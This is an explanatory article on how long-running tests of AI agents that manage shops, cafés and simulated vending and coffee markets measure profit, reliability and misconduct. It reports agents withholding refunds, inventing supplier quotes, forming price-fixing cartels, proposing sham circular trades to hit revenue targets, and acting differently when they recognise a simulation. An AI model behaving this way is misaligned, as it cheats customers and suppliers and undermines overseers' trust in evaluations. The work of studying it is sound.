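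In a three-day test, that employee would have worked at most three shifts, and two late arrivals might have been bad luck. The policy would probably still have been in the agent's context. The agent could therefore have looked like a manager that writes sensible rules and remembers them, nearly the opposite of what Andon Labs saw over several months.

Luna also repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to pick it up. Telling Luna about the cover made no lasting difference. A three-day test might have caught the first request, but not that the mistake returned after Luna was corrected. The clerk eventually learned when to ignore Luna's instructions, and told *IEEE Spectrum*, "It's almost like I'm running the store". He also called Luna a decent manager who was flexible about time off. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* likewise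 describes the staff as content.

Dealing with suppliers takes time too. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post from its 13th day in business, Luna mentioned sellers who had stopped replying and local artists who had agreed to supply goods on consignment, which means the shop pays them only after an item sells. An agent could make such an agreement within three days, but neither side would yet know whether the goods would sell or whether the agent would remember to pay.

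In its first week, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven. The staff warned that the eggs would probably explode. A three-day test might well have caught the egg mistake. Mona also noticed that fresh tomatoes were going bad too quickly, so it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. An agent can make that mistake only after it has run the kitchen long enough for food to spoil. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes these examples from Andon Labs and objects that such experiments also take up outsiders' time, including that of suppliers and the police.

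Mona also obtained the café's permits for food handling and outdoor seating, which involves applying to an authority and waiting for an answer. An agent with three days would have to choose a business that didn't need a permit, so the tester would learn nothing about how it deals with officials.

The most important thing a short test leaves out is probably repeat customers. Luna wrote in its post, "The novelty brings people in once", and the café's figures suggest the same. Three days after opening, the café was probably selling several times as much as it would in November. A short test of a new shop mainly measures how many people are curious about it, and a shop with an AI manager may attract more curiosity than most.

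Andon Labs also found that its agents' language became more grandiose over time, especially when they talked to other agents. When human staff were slow to process some refunds, one chief executive agent filled its notes with talk of an apocalypse in its "empire". In extreme cases, the agents became so preoccupied with the supposed emergency that they stopped using their tools efficiently.

### Human help, new tools and new models

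The office shop lost money in the spring of 2025 and was making money late that year. In between, Anthropic changed the shop's model, instructions and tools, and added two agents. It made the changes gradually and acknowledges that the phases weren't clearly separated. Its graph of rising profits therefore can't show that an agent learned to run a shop, or how much the newer models contributed.

Suppose a shop is losing $50 a week. In the same month, it gets a newer model and a rule about checking prices, and afterwards it earns $50 a week. Either change could have produced the whole $100 weekly improvement, or each could have produced part of it. A tester could separate their effects by running four similar shops: one with neither change, one with only the new model, one with only the new rule, and one with both. Running the same test on simulated copies of a real shop would be cheaper.

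Real businesses often replace their software and staff, so a shop that gets regular improvements is a realistic test of whether a company can make money with an AI shopkeeper and a team of engineers. It doesn't show much about whether one agent can stay sensible for a year without help.

People had to do physical work the agents couldn't, such as carrying crates of drinks, but they also prevented serious mistakes. One agent agreed to sell MacBooks for $5 each to people posing as an Andon Labs employee, and the order was stopped only because a human had to approve every purchase. Claudius and Cash were both ready to sign a contract for onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Luna's dismissal of the employee who had been late also depended on people at Andon Labs, although *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just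 Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) attributes the decision to the agent.

Help of this kind makes a long run look better than it would otherwise have been. A short run can make the agent look more independent than it is, because the run may end before the agent needs help. If an agent needs rescuing once every two weeks on average, and the rescues come at random, a three-day test has only about a 19% chance of including one, while a quarter would include about six. Testers could count the rescues and estimate what would probably have happened if nobody had stepped in. They could also report the typical time between rescues, which would be more useful than the profit.

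By June 2026, Petersson was telling Fortune that a person could hardly run the office machine any better. But Andon Market, which an agent had also been running for months, was losing money at the time. One difference is that the office machine stands in front of hundreds of employees who already know about it, while a shop on the street has to attract strangers. Agents in the contests lasting one to four days also had trouble finding customers, so the length of the run is probably not the main reason these businesses struggle.

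### A lease instead of an end date

None of these agents seems to have had a set closing date. The instructions that Anthropic published for Claudius don't include one, and the only ending they describe is bankruptcy, if the balance falls below $0. Luna had a three-year lease. The Associated Press reported in May that it wasn't clear how long the café experiment would last.

A lease sets how long rent is due, but not when a tester will check the account. The agent therefore has no final day by which to sell off its stock, and it has reason to buy things that last. A $5,000 mural costs about $56 a day over a quarter and less than $5 a day over three years. According to Qahwa World's *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager*, Mona signed a three-year electricity contract. That could be a good decision if the café stays open and an expensive one if it closes within a year, but nobody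 has reported whether Mona considered the difference.

Andon Market may run out of money long before its lease ends. Its account fell by $40,000 in about five months, or $8,000 a month. At that rate, the remaining $60,000 would last another seven and a half months, until about a year after the shop opened, with two years of rent still to pay. It may last longer, since some of the $40,000 was spent on setting up. An agent planning for three years would keep investing in the shop, while one planning for seven months would cut costs immediately. Neither period is a real limit if Andon Labs is willing to add money whenever the account runs low.

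An open-ended job can also have shorter deadlines within it. Seymour Cash set Claudius a revenue target of $15,000 for the third quarter. In one message, Cash reported sales of $2,649.20 so far and a gap of $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too small. A target like this might lead an agent to offer discounts in the last week of September to reach it, even though the shop would still be open in October.

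To find out which of these dates an agent is planning for, a tester could ask it how long it expects the shop to stay open, then check whether its orders and contracts fit the answer.

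## Lying, collusion and other misconduct in pursuit of profit

An agent that avoids paying a refund keeps that money in its final balance, and it can gain far more by lying to a supplier. Suppose an agent spends $400 a month on stock and gets 25% off by inventing a cheaper quote from a rival supplier. It saves $1,200 over a year. The lie reduces the balance only if it leads to a cost, such as a lost customer or higher prices from a supplier. Someone who compared only the final balances would mistake the lying for better negotiation.

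### Counting misconduct separately from profit

Andon Labs treats capabilities and misbehaviour as separate categories when it monitors its real vending machines. Its posts about simulations mostly quote striking passages from the agents' messages and reasoning, which show that an agent did something once but not how often agents do it.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) classified 2,583 e-mails from 20 runs of Vending-Bench Arena, with 13 models, to measure how often they were misaligned. In this version of the test, several agents, usually four, run competing machines at one location for a simulated year. They share customers and can send each other e-mails, money or goods.

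The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 first assigned each e-mail to a category from a fixed list, with the names of the models hidden. Five categories count as misconduct: threats, explicit price-fixing, hints at price-fixing, manipulation and false factual claims. Agents may cut or raise their own prices and pool their orders to reach a supplier's minimum.

A program then checked the factual claims against the simulator's records. If an agent e-mails "I paid you $60 yesterday" and the ledger shows no payment, the claim counts as false. Finally, a language model read a summary of the sender's reasoning for signs that the sender meant to mislead.

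By this method, 12.6% of the e-mails contained misconduct. It occurred in all 20 runs, and 59 of the 79 agents sent at least one such e-mail.

To test the first step, one of the researchers labelled 50 e-mails by hand, and the model agreed on 92% of them. Agreement was high partly because most e-mails are harmless. The published error rates imply that the researcher found misconduct in seven of the 50, so a model that never flagged anything would have agreed on 86%. The model caught four of the seven and wrongly flagged one of the other 43.

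Li and colleagues also repeated the whole process with judges from Google and OpenAI, which gave rates of 11.5% and 10.4%. All three judges flagged 7.4% of the e-mails, and at least one flagged 16.6%. The result therefore probably does not depend on one company's model. But all three judges gave identical verdicts on the 50 hand-labelled e-mails, including the same mistakes, so they may also make the same mistakes on other e-mails.

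About 65% of the flagged e-mails made false factual claims, mostly about payments or deliveries that hadn't happened, but these weren't necessarily lies. Li and colleagues had reasoning summaries for 131 of these e-mails, and their main judge found no stated intention to deceive in any of them. For the other kinds of misconduct, it found such an intention in 33 of 87 cases. The summaries can leave things out, so the true numbers may be higher.

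Agents could have checked their payment claims against their bank records, and for 73% of the false claims, the agent had looked at those records within the previous simulated day. It may still have misread or forgotten them. The recipient is misled either way, but an owner would need different fixes for carelessness and dishonesty. Excluding these false claims lowers the rate of misconduct to 4.4%.

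### Claude Opus 4.6 in Vending-Bench 2

In February 2026, Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench 2, instructing it to "do whatever it takes" to maximise its balance after a year. According to Inc. magazine, the model set a record with an average of $8,017, which Futurism reports was over five runs.

The agent made some of its money dishonestly. It promised a customer a $3.50 refund and never paid it, which Claude World, a site that summarised Andon Labs' findings, lists as "refund avoidance". It also got a 40% price cut from a supplier by falsely claiming to be a loyal customer, and it invented quotes from other suppliers. The false loyalty claim probably earned far more than the unpaid refund, because a lower price can save money on every later order, so the lie is worth more in a longer run.

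The wording of the instruction makes this conduct harder to interpret. An employee told to do whatever it takes might reasonably take that as permission to bend the rules, and many people accept bluffing in a game. But owners do give pushy instructions, and a customer who isn't paid the $3.50 they are owed loses the same amount whatever the owner said. Andon Labs would have to run the same model with and without the phrase to find out how much it matters.

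In its own report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic described the model as well aligned, with an overall rate of misaligned behaviour about as low as its predecessor's. Both accounts can be right, since a model can behave well on average across many tests and still behave badly in one that rewards dishonesty.

### Price-fixing in Vending-Bench Arena

Competing agents can also make money by colluding. Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals in Vending-Bench Arena into a cartel, a group of competitors that agree on prices. In an e-mail to an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro, which Li and colleagues reproduce, it proposed charging $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water "to keep margins healthy for everyone". In the United States and the European Union, an agreement like this between real companies is illegal even if they never carry it out.

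Anthropic's next models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, behaved similarly. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the three models between them formed cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8, which Andon Labs tested in May, only fixed prices, and did so less often than the earlier models.

Opus 4.8 also earned less, but most of the failures that Andon Labs describes have little to do with honesty. The model sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and it often left its machine mostly empty. It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high, and a refusal to invent quotes could explain part of that.

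When Opus 4.8 declined to collude, the reason usually seemed to be the risk of punishment. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had instead written that ethics mattered more than short-term gains. This difference could matter near the end of a period, when a penalty may come too late to affect the results.

Misconduct increased again with the next model. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) describes five Arena runs in which only Claude Fable 5 proposed price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 never did. In separate internal simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten.

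Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered presenting it as "market stabilization". It colluded and still finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. It refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it.

In July, Andon Labs ran a simulated vending competition between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which e-mailed each other under pseudonyms (*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*, Vending Times, 2026). Reece (2026) recounts that all three were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest machine, so Sol gave up one cent per bottle to take most of the sales.

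Opus 5 broke 11 such truces, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. TechFeed reports that after breaking one with Kimi, Opus 5 waited a week before admitting it. Counting broken truces as misconduct is awkward because, although the deception harms the rival, customers benefit when a cartel collapses.

Opus 5 treated its customers badly, but less openly than Opus 4.6. It didn't falsely promise refunds, but it ignored complaints that deserved them and paid out $8.54 across six runs. It also offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Five days before Andon Labs published these results, Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models.

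Models from other companies also lie for profit. GPT-6 Sol misled suppliers in September, and two models sent false invoices to real people in the 72-hour test. Models that earn more don't consistently behave better or worse. Across 12 models, Li and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.07) between how much a model earned when it ran a machine alone and how often it sent e-mails containing misconduct.

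Agents also often acted on their improper e-mails. When an e-mail contained both misconduct and a promise to send money or goods, the agent kept the promise 57% of the time, compared with 32% for promises in ordinary e-mails. The 57% figure comes from only 58 promises, but it is a reason to take such e-mails seriously as plans.

### A coffee market over one quarter

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest simulation of a single quarter. In its coffee market, two agents run farms, two run roasting companies and two run shops, and they trade with one another for 90 simulated days. Each starts with $7,000. The model under evaluation runs one of the roasting companies, and copies of Claude Sonnet 5.5 run the other five businesses.

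The score is net income, which is revenue minus costs. The simulator values unsold coffee at its cost or its recent market price, whichever is lower, so an agent has little reason to empty its warehouse before day 90.

The table shows the average of three runs. Sugiura and colleagues also ran five of the models for 30 days.

| Who ran Roaster A | Net income over 90 days | Net income over 30 days |
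|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $15,925 | $4,324 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $14,369 | $3,046 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5,577 | $1,854 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $5,040 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $3,559 | $740 |
| Rule-based baseline | $3,163 | – |
| GLM-5.3 | $2,644 | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $2,471 | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$210 | $1,122 |
| No activity | −$2,806 | – |

Seven of the eight models made a profit over the quarter, and the best two earned more than four times as much as the baseline program. Sonnet 5.5 made its profit partly by bargaining very hard with its suppliers. The two farms earned about $3,100 between them when it ran Roaster A, compared with $10,500 when GPT-6 Astra did. Much of Sonnet's profit came out of the farms' income, though hard bargaining isn't misconduct.

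A three-day test would have missed all three of Claude Haiku 4.5's failures in an earlier version of the study, which used models from the spring of 2026. The model stopped trading on about day 26, day 66 and day 25 of its three runs and did nothing for the rest of each quarter, although its reasoning stayed coherent throughout.

No version lasts only a few days, and the 30-day runs don't cleanly show what a shorter period does because Sugiura and colleagues also moved the main events. A festival that quadruples demand takes up 7 of the 30 days and 14 of the 90, and bad weather reduces the harvest for 5 days in one version and 7 in the other. Sonnet 5.5 earned $144 a day over 30 days and $177 a day over 90, while Opus 5.5 earned $62 a day in both.

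None of the eight models sent a message to the competing roaster during the 90-day runs, so none proposed fixing prices with it. This result is encouraging but limited, because Sugiura and colleagues looked for inflated trades between the roasters, a measure that wouldn't detect lies to a farmer or a shop.

Misconduct appeared in 30-day runs when both roasters had a revenue target. GPT-6 Astra proposed circular trades, in which two companies sell goods back and forth at inflated prices. If each roaster sells the other 20 kg of coffee at $80 a kilogram, both record $1,600 in revenue, although no outside customer has bought anything and neither company is richer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every such proposal when it ran the other roaster, but other models often accepted.

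Sugiura and colleagues then let Astra run both roasters and tried adding one sentence to the instructions.

| Instruction, 30-day runs | Runs with inflated circular trades | Average revenue | Average net income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue target | 3 of 3 | $34,514 | $187 |
| Target and a warning of an outside audit | 0 of 3 | $17,252 | −$2,065 |
| Target and a ban on trades without economic substance | 0 of 3 | $17,394 | −$3,896 |

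If the extra sentences had made no difference, the chance of all three runs with circular trades falling in the first row would have been about 1 in 84. Every run lasted 30 days, so a short period alone can't explain the fraud. With either sentence, Astra tried to reach the target honestly by selling real coffee below cost, which lost money. An owner who sets a revenue target may therefore lose money even when the agent is honest.

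The earlier version of the study also used a revenue target and found no circular trading. The newer models may be more capable of organising it, but changes to the simulator could also explain the difference.

### Fewer improper e-mails as the year goes on

Li and colleagues found that the odds of an e-mail containing misconduct fell by about 10% for every 30 days of the simulated year. They had expected misconduct to increase, because agents tend to lose coherence in long runs and people in repeated games often stop cooperating shortly before a known last round.

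The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20% of e-mails contain misconduct, the odds are 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25. An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another, so a ratio of 1 would mean no change. Li and colleagues estimate a ratio of 0.895 per 30 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.836 to 0.959.

The ratio compounds, so over a quarter it is

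*0.895 × 0.895 × 0.895 ≈ 0.72*

The same calculation for the ends of the interval gives 0.58 and 0.88. The odds therefore fall by about 28% over 90 days, and plausibly by 12% to 42%. The table applies the estimate to an invented starting rate of 20%.

| Simulated days elapsed | Odds | Share of e-mails with misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 20.0% |
| 30 | 0.224 | 18.3% |
| 90 | 0.179 | 15.2% |
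| 365 | 0.065 | 6.1% |

One possible explanation for the decline is that the agents with more misconduct went bankrupt earlier. If one agent commits misconduct in 30% of its e-mails and another in 10%, and both write equally often, the overall rate is 20%. If the first goes bankrupt on day 180, the rate drops to 10%, although neither agent has changed. To test this explanation, Li and colleagues compared each agent's later e-mails with its own earlier ones, which would show no decline in the example. In the real data, the ratio was still 0.89, and a second method that also compares agents only with themselves gave 0.86. Bankruptcies may therefore contribute to the decline, but they can't explain all of it.

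Li and colleagues offer two other explanations, but their data can't distinguish between them. Agents may test their rivals early on, by proposing a cartel or trying a bluff, and settle into a routine once they know how the others respond. Or they may put less effort into influencing their rivals as the end approaches, because they have less time to benefit.

Stock shortages might also contribute to misconduct. An agent with unusually little stock had 1.58 times the odds of sending a message judged to be misconduct, though the estimate is smaller and less certain with the other two judges. Agents start the year with nothing to sell, so shortages may be more common in the early weeks.

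The agents also responded to each other's behaviour. If a rival had recently sent an agent an e-mail containing misconduct, the odds that the agent's next e-mail to that rival also contained misconduct were 1.65 times as high. A starting rate of 20%, for example, would rise to about 29%. A model that behaves well among honest rivals may therefore not do so among dishonest ones.

The decline in misconduct doesn't rule out a burst at the end of the year. Li and colleagues fitted one steady trend to the whole year, and the last week is only 2% of it. Agents could behave better from January to mid-December and then lie freely for a few days without reversing the trend. Testing for this would require a separate estimate for the final days.

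### Day 90 of a year and day 90 of a quarter

Every run in the study lasted a simulated year unless the agent went bankrupt, so the decline shows how conduct changes during a run of that length. It doesn't show that agents given a longer period behave better. On day 90 of a year-long run, an agent still has 275 days to benefit from a discount or be hurt by a bad reputation, whereas a quarter-long run would be over by then.

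The explanations make opposite predictions about shorter runs. If agents misbehave early because they are testing their rivals, a 30-day run would consist mostly of testing and should have a high rate of misconduct throughout. If they misbehave early because a cartel or a lie has most of the year to pay off, agents with only 30 days should start with a lower rate. Further analysis of the same e-mails can't show which explanation is right, because in a run of fixed length the time elapsed determines the time remaining.

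## What these runs show about reliability

Reliability is the chance that an agent completes a period without a specified failure, such as bankruptcy, an unpaid refund or a lie to a supplier. An owner who gives an agent a business for a quarter will want to know that chance for the whole quarter.

An agent can have a higher average profit than another and still be less reliable. Suppose agent A earns $10,000 in nine runs out of ten and goes bankrupt in the tenth with nothing, while agent B earns $4,000 every time. A's average is higher, at $9,000, but B is more reliable. The tester has to say in advance what counts as failure, because an agent can reliably avoid one kind of failure and still be useless. An idle agent in Vending-Bench 2, for example, would always survive a quarter but never make a profit.

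Even in short tasks, an agent can produce a correct result and still commit a safety failure. ShellBench, announced in November in Koc's *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (2026), tests agents on 100 everyday tasks. Agents met the requirements for a correct result in 26,151 runs, but 2,589 of those runs, about one in ten, also contained a safety failure, according to EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026).

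### From one day to a quarter

If an agent has a chance *r* of getting through any one day without the failure, and the days are independent, its reliability over *T* days is *r*ᵀ.

| Daily reliability | 3 days | 90 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 40% | 3% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 91% | 69% |

You can't distinguish these two agents with a single three-day run, because both will almost certainly get through it. Even over 20 three-day runs, the weaker agent has a 55% chance of a perfect record, compared with 94% for the stronger one. Over five 90-day runs, those chances fall to 1% and 64%.

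Those five quarters contain 450 days, the same number as 150 three-day runs. The short runs would be just as informative if the risk were equal on every day, but some failures take more than three days to develop. In CEO-Bench, for example, none of the top three models' nine runs went bankrupt before day 90, though four did later.

The agent at the Stockholm café made a similar mistake about its own records. According to Petersson, Andon Labs asked the agent, by then running on GPT-5.5, to justify the café's opening hours. It replied that they were the best hours because there were no sales outside them, but the café had never been open at any other time. A tester who concludes from three-day runs that an agent won't fail in its second month makes the same mistake.

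### When multiplying gives the wrong answer

Multiplying daily rates assumes that failures are spread evenly, and often they aren't. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of failing each day in one market out of ten and never fails in the other nine. Its average risk on the first day is 1%, and it gets through 97% of three-day runs, just like an agent with a steady 99% daily reliability. But it gets through 90% of 90-day runs, compared with 40% for the steady agent, because all its failures happen in the same tenth of the markets.

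An agent's mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely, or the agent can repair them. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measured both effects in programming. The researchers gave ten models 280 chains of 20 requests, each building on the code the agent left after the previous one. Hidden tests checked every step, but the agent didn't see the results.

On average, the models completed 95% of requests taken one at a time. If failures were independent, a model would complete 20 in a row 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). That is close to the 39% of chains that had no failed request or broken test at any point, but it underestimates how often the code worked at the end. 51% of the chains ended with code that passed every test, including 12% in which the agent had made a mistake earlier.

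Such recoveries were the exception. After a mistake the agent hadn't noticed, the next request failed about twice as often. The models also tended to fail on the same chains. On the first attempt, 16% of the chains were completed by all ten models and another 16% by none. If the models had failed independently, fewer than one chain would have fallen into these groups.

This matters less to a business when the agent can fix the failure, such as forgetting to reorder goods, than when the failure is permanent, such as bankruptcy. A shop also gives an agent more feedback than these programming chains did, since an empty shelf eventually reduces sales. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that a check had failed, and gave them one chance to fix the problem, the share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. Requests that followed a repaired mistake failed no more often than usual. A monthly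 outside check of the stock might help a shop agent in the same way, and would be easy to test in a simulator.

### Subtasks inside whole projects

*HandsOffBench* (Chua, December 2026) reports evidence that testing the parts of a job separately is not a substitute for long runs. An agent that can find a supplier, set a price and answer a complaint may still be unable to run a shop. The test consists of 32 everyday projects in a simulated world with 70 web applications. Each project has several subtasks, and later ones depend on decisions, figures and files from earlier ones. A project can take thousands of steps.

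The best model fully completed 31.5% of the subtasks with a minimal harness and 38.5% with a more developed one. No combination of model and harness finished a whole project, which isn't surprising given these rates. If a project had five subtasks, an agent with an independent 38.5% chance of completing each would finish fewer than one project in a hundred.

Agents also attempted a subset of the subtasks separately, with the same scoring criteria, and did substantially better on them than inside the complete projects. Harder subtasks or stricter marking therefore can't explain the difference.

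The agents may have done worse because they inherited their own earlier errors, or because they had a long history to keep track of. The programming chains suggest that inherited errors are enough to cause a decline. Each request in a chain began a new conversation, so the agent had no long history to track, yet the models completed an average of 74% of requests in chains, compared with 95% of requests given on their own. Running a business involves both problems, so tests of single skills will probably make an agent look more reliable than it would be over a business quarter.

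Partial credit can mislead in the same way. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports a later test of six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A score of 65% means that much of the work was right, but the share of jobs ready to use could be lower.

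### What a few perfect runs can rule out

Suppose an agent gets through all its runs without the specified failure. If its true failure rate per run is *p*, the chance of *n* perfect runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester can find the highest failure rate that would still produce such a record 5% of the time by solving

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate compatible with them at 95% confidence |
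|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Even if an agent avoids bankruptcy in all five of its runs on the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard, five runs are too few to rule out a true bankruptcy rate as high as 45%. Similarly, Claude Fable 5 went bankrupt in one of its three CEO-Bench runs, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

A tester would need 59 quarter-length runs without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that an agent fails in no more than 5% of quarters. In simulated vending, the model fees would be roughly $1,500 for GPT-6 Sol or $12,000 for GPT-6 Astra, so a company could afford to do this before trusting an agent with real money. The result would apply only to the simulated market and to the failure the tester had chosen to look for.

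### Twenty attempts at the same task

Microsoft's ThinkingBox is a test environment built to measure consistency. *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* explains it with a hotel booking. A customer asks for a quiet room. The agent takes the booking reference, checks the reservation and replies that it has added the request, but the field for special requests is still empty. Anyone reading the conversation would count this as a success. ThinkingBox counts it as a failure because it compares the records the agent leaves with those a correct job would leave. It also catches an agent that makes the right change to the wrong booking.

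Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, used ThinkingBox to test models on 507 tasks from five kinds of business, including retail, travel and car insurance. Each model attempted every task 20 times, always starting from the same records. The table includes figures for GPT-5.4 from Microsoft's account. The last row shows what would happen if every attempt at every task independently had a 65% chance of success.

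| Model | Average success rate | Tasks completed at least once in 20 | Tasks completed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | – | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | – | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 10.9% |
| Independent attempts | 65% | 100% | 0.02% |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same average, but Opus 5 completed about 241 tasks every time, while GPT-5.4 completed 128. An owner who needs the same kind of refund handled correctly every day should therefore prefer Opus 5.

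Both models were also far more consistent than they would be if the outcome of each attempt were independent, because their failures cluster in particular tasks. GPT-5.4 never completed 45 of the 507 tasks. An owner can therefore find out which jobs an agent tends to get wrong and give them to a person.

Consistency alone doesn't make an agent reliable, since an agent can fail consistently. On Princeton HAL's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a public scoreboard for agents that handle airline customers, an agent with 32% accuracy and one with 81% have the same overall consistency score, 0.76.

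About 80% of the failures in ThinkingBox, averaged across models, involved an agent that didn't recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search. Some agents carried on as if the action had worked. The first Vending-Bench agents did much the same when they tried to stock goods that hadn't arrived. In ThinkingBox, though, mistakes don't carry over, because each attempt starts from clean records, and a typical task needs only four to nine actions. The test can therefore show how consistently an agent handles one refund request, but not how it would handle the same request after two months of its own mistakes had built up in a shop's accounts.

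### Many runs of one market

A tester learns less from 20 attempts at one task than from one attempt at each of 20 tasks. Li, Ko and colleagues therefore keep each task's 20 attempts together when they estimate the uncertainty. Their standard error for Opus 5's average is 1.9 percentage points, whereas treating all 10,140 attempts as independent would have given about 0.5. The attempts estimate the average only about as precisely as 600 independent ones would.

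The same applies to simulated markets. Suppose an agent goes bankrupt in every market where its main supplier closes early and in no others, and the supplier closes early in one market in five. A tester who runs a single market 59 times will find either no bankruptcies or 59. If there are none, the table of perfect runs would put the failure rate at no more than 5%, which is correct for that market, but the rate across markets is 20%.

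One run in each of 59 markets would reveal the problem, but it couldn't show whether the agent fails by chance or because of the market. It would be better to use fewer markets and repeat the run in each, such as five runs in each of 12 markets. The markets also have to differ in ways that matter, such as which suppliers are honest and when demand changes. Changing only the daily random noise in sales would make the results look more general than they are.

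### When the agent knows nobody is real

Simulation awareness is an agent's recognition that it is in a test. It affects conduct more directly than bookkeeping, because breaking a promise to a simulated customer hurts nobody, while a wrong sum is still wrong in a simulation.

Agents sometimes reason that their actions matter less in a simulation. Petersson described a run in which Claude Fable considered keeping a refund it owed for a faulty item. According to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* (2026), the agent's reason was that "this person is simulated anyway so it doesn't hurt anyone". Petersson also cited reports from Anthropic that its models behave differently when they recognise a simulation.

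An agent that is aware it is in a simulation could therefore misbehave more than it would in a real shop. It may treat lying to a simulated supplier as part of a game, and still be honest with a real one. But awareness could also reduce misconduct, if the agent suspects that the testers are grading its ethics. Claude Fable 5.2 suspected traps in Vending-Bench 2, which gave it a reason to behave well. Awareness also needn't change conduct. Fable 5 called price-fixing wrong "even in a simulation", but later fixed prices.

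Suppose an agent recognises the simulation in half its runs, and lies in 10% of those runs and 30% of the others. The tester would measure a lying rate of 20%, but the rate with real people would be 30%. If the rates were reversed, the tester would still measure 20%, but the real rate would be 10%. The real rate of misconduct can therefore be higher or lower than the measured one.

To test whether believing it is in a simulation changes how an agent behaves, a tester could run the same market twice and tell the agent in one version that every customer is simulated. If refunds fell in that version, the belief would be the cause. This would be better evidence than comparing runs in which the agent mentions a simulation with those in which it doesn't. A strange offer from a supplier might make an agent both more suspicious and more inclined to bargain dishonestly, and an agent can recognise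 a test without saying so in writing. Even with the better experiment, the tester wouldn't know how often agents hold that belief when nobody has told them.

An agent that treats simulated people worse could also harm real people if it mistakes a real shop for a test. A customer owed a refund would then not get it.

### Copies of real shops

Andon Labs responds by starting a simulation from a real business. The company saves everything the agent has experienced up to some moment, copies the shop's accounts, messages and tools, and runs the copy with simulated people from that point. The agent in the copy has a real history, and Petersson reports that it seems much less aware of being in a simulation, especially in the first few turns.

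Andon Labs also lets agents run real radio stations. When a listener asked the station run by Gemini for a song strongly associated with Nazi marches, Gemini played it. A single incident doesn't show how often this would happen, so Andon Labs copied the station and repeated the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of its trials, Gemini 3.5 Flash played it in about half, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it. Some of Gemini's reasoning mentioned the song's history and the need for care before it played the song.

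Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no failures in 25 trials, but their failure rates on this request could still be as high as 11%. The trials all use the same history and request, so they resemble 25 runs of a single market. The models might respond differently to another listener with a better excuse.

In another demonstration, Petersson copied the gift shop in San Francisco minutes before using the copy on stage. Petersson asked the agent whether it thought it was in a simulation, and it replied that it was running a real shop. It then refused an order to delete everything on its computer. The reply is weak evidence of what the agent believed, because an agent may repeat the description in its instructions without considering the question.

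A copy will probably become less convincing the longer it runs. ZenML notes that it's unclear how long the effect lasts and that a few turns may be too short for testing complex behaviour. A few turns are enough to find out whether an agent will pay a particular refund, but not whether it will still be paying refunds in three months. By then, most of its history would be simulated.

Andon Labs also has to invent the customers' replies after the copy begins. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared language-model imitations of people with the people themselves and found five systematic distortions. If simulated customers complain less than actual customers would, for example, an agent that neglects them will keep more of its sales than it would in practice, and the real history before the copy can't correct this.

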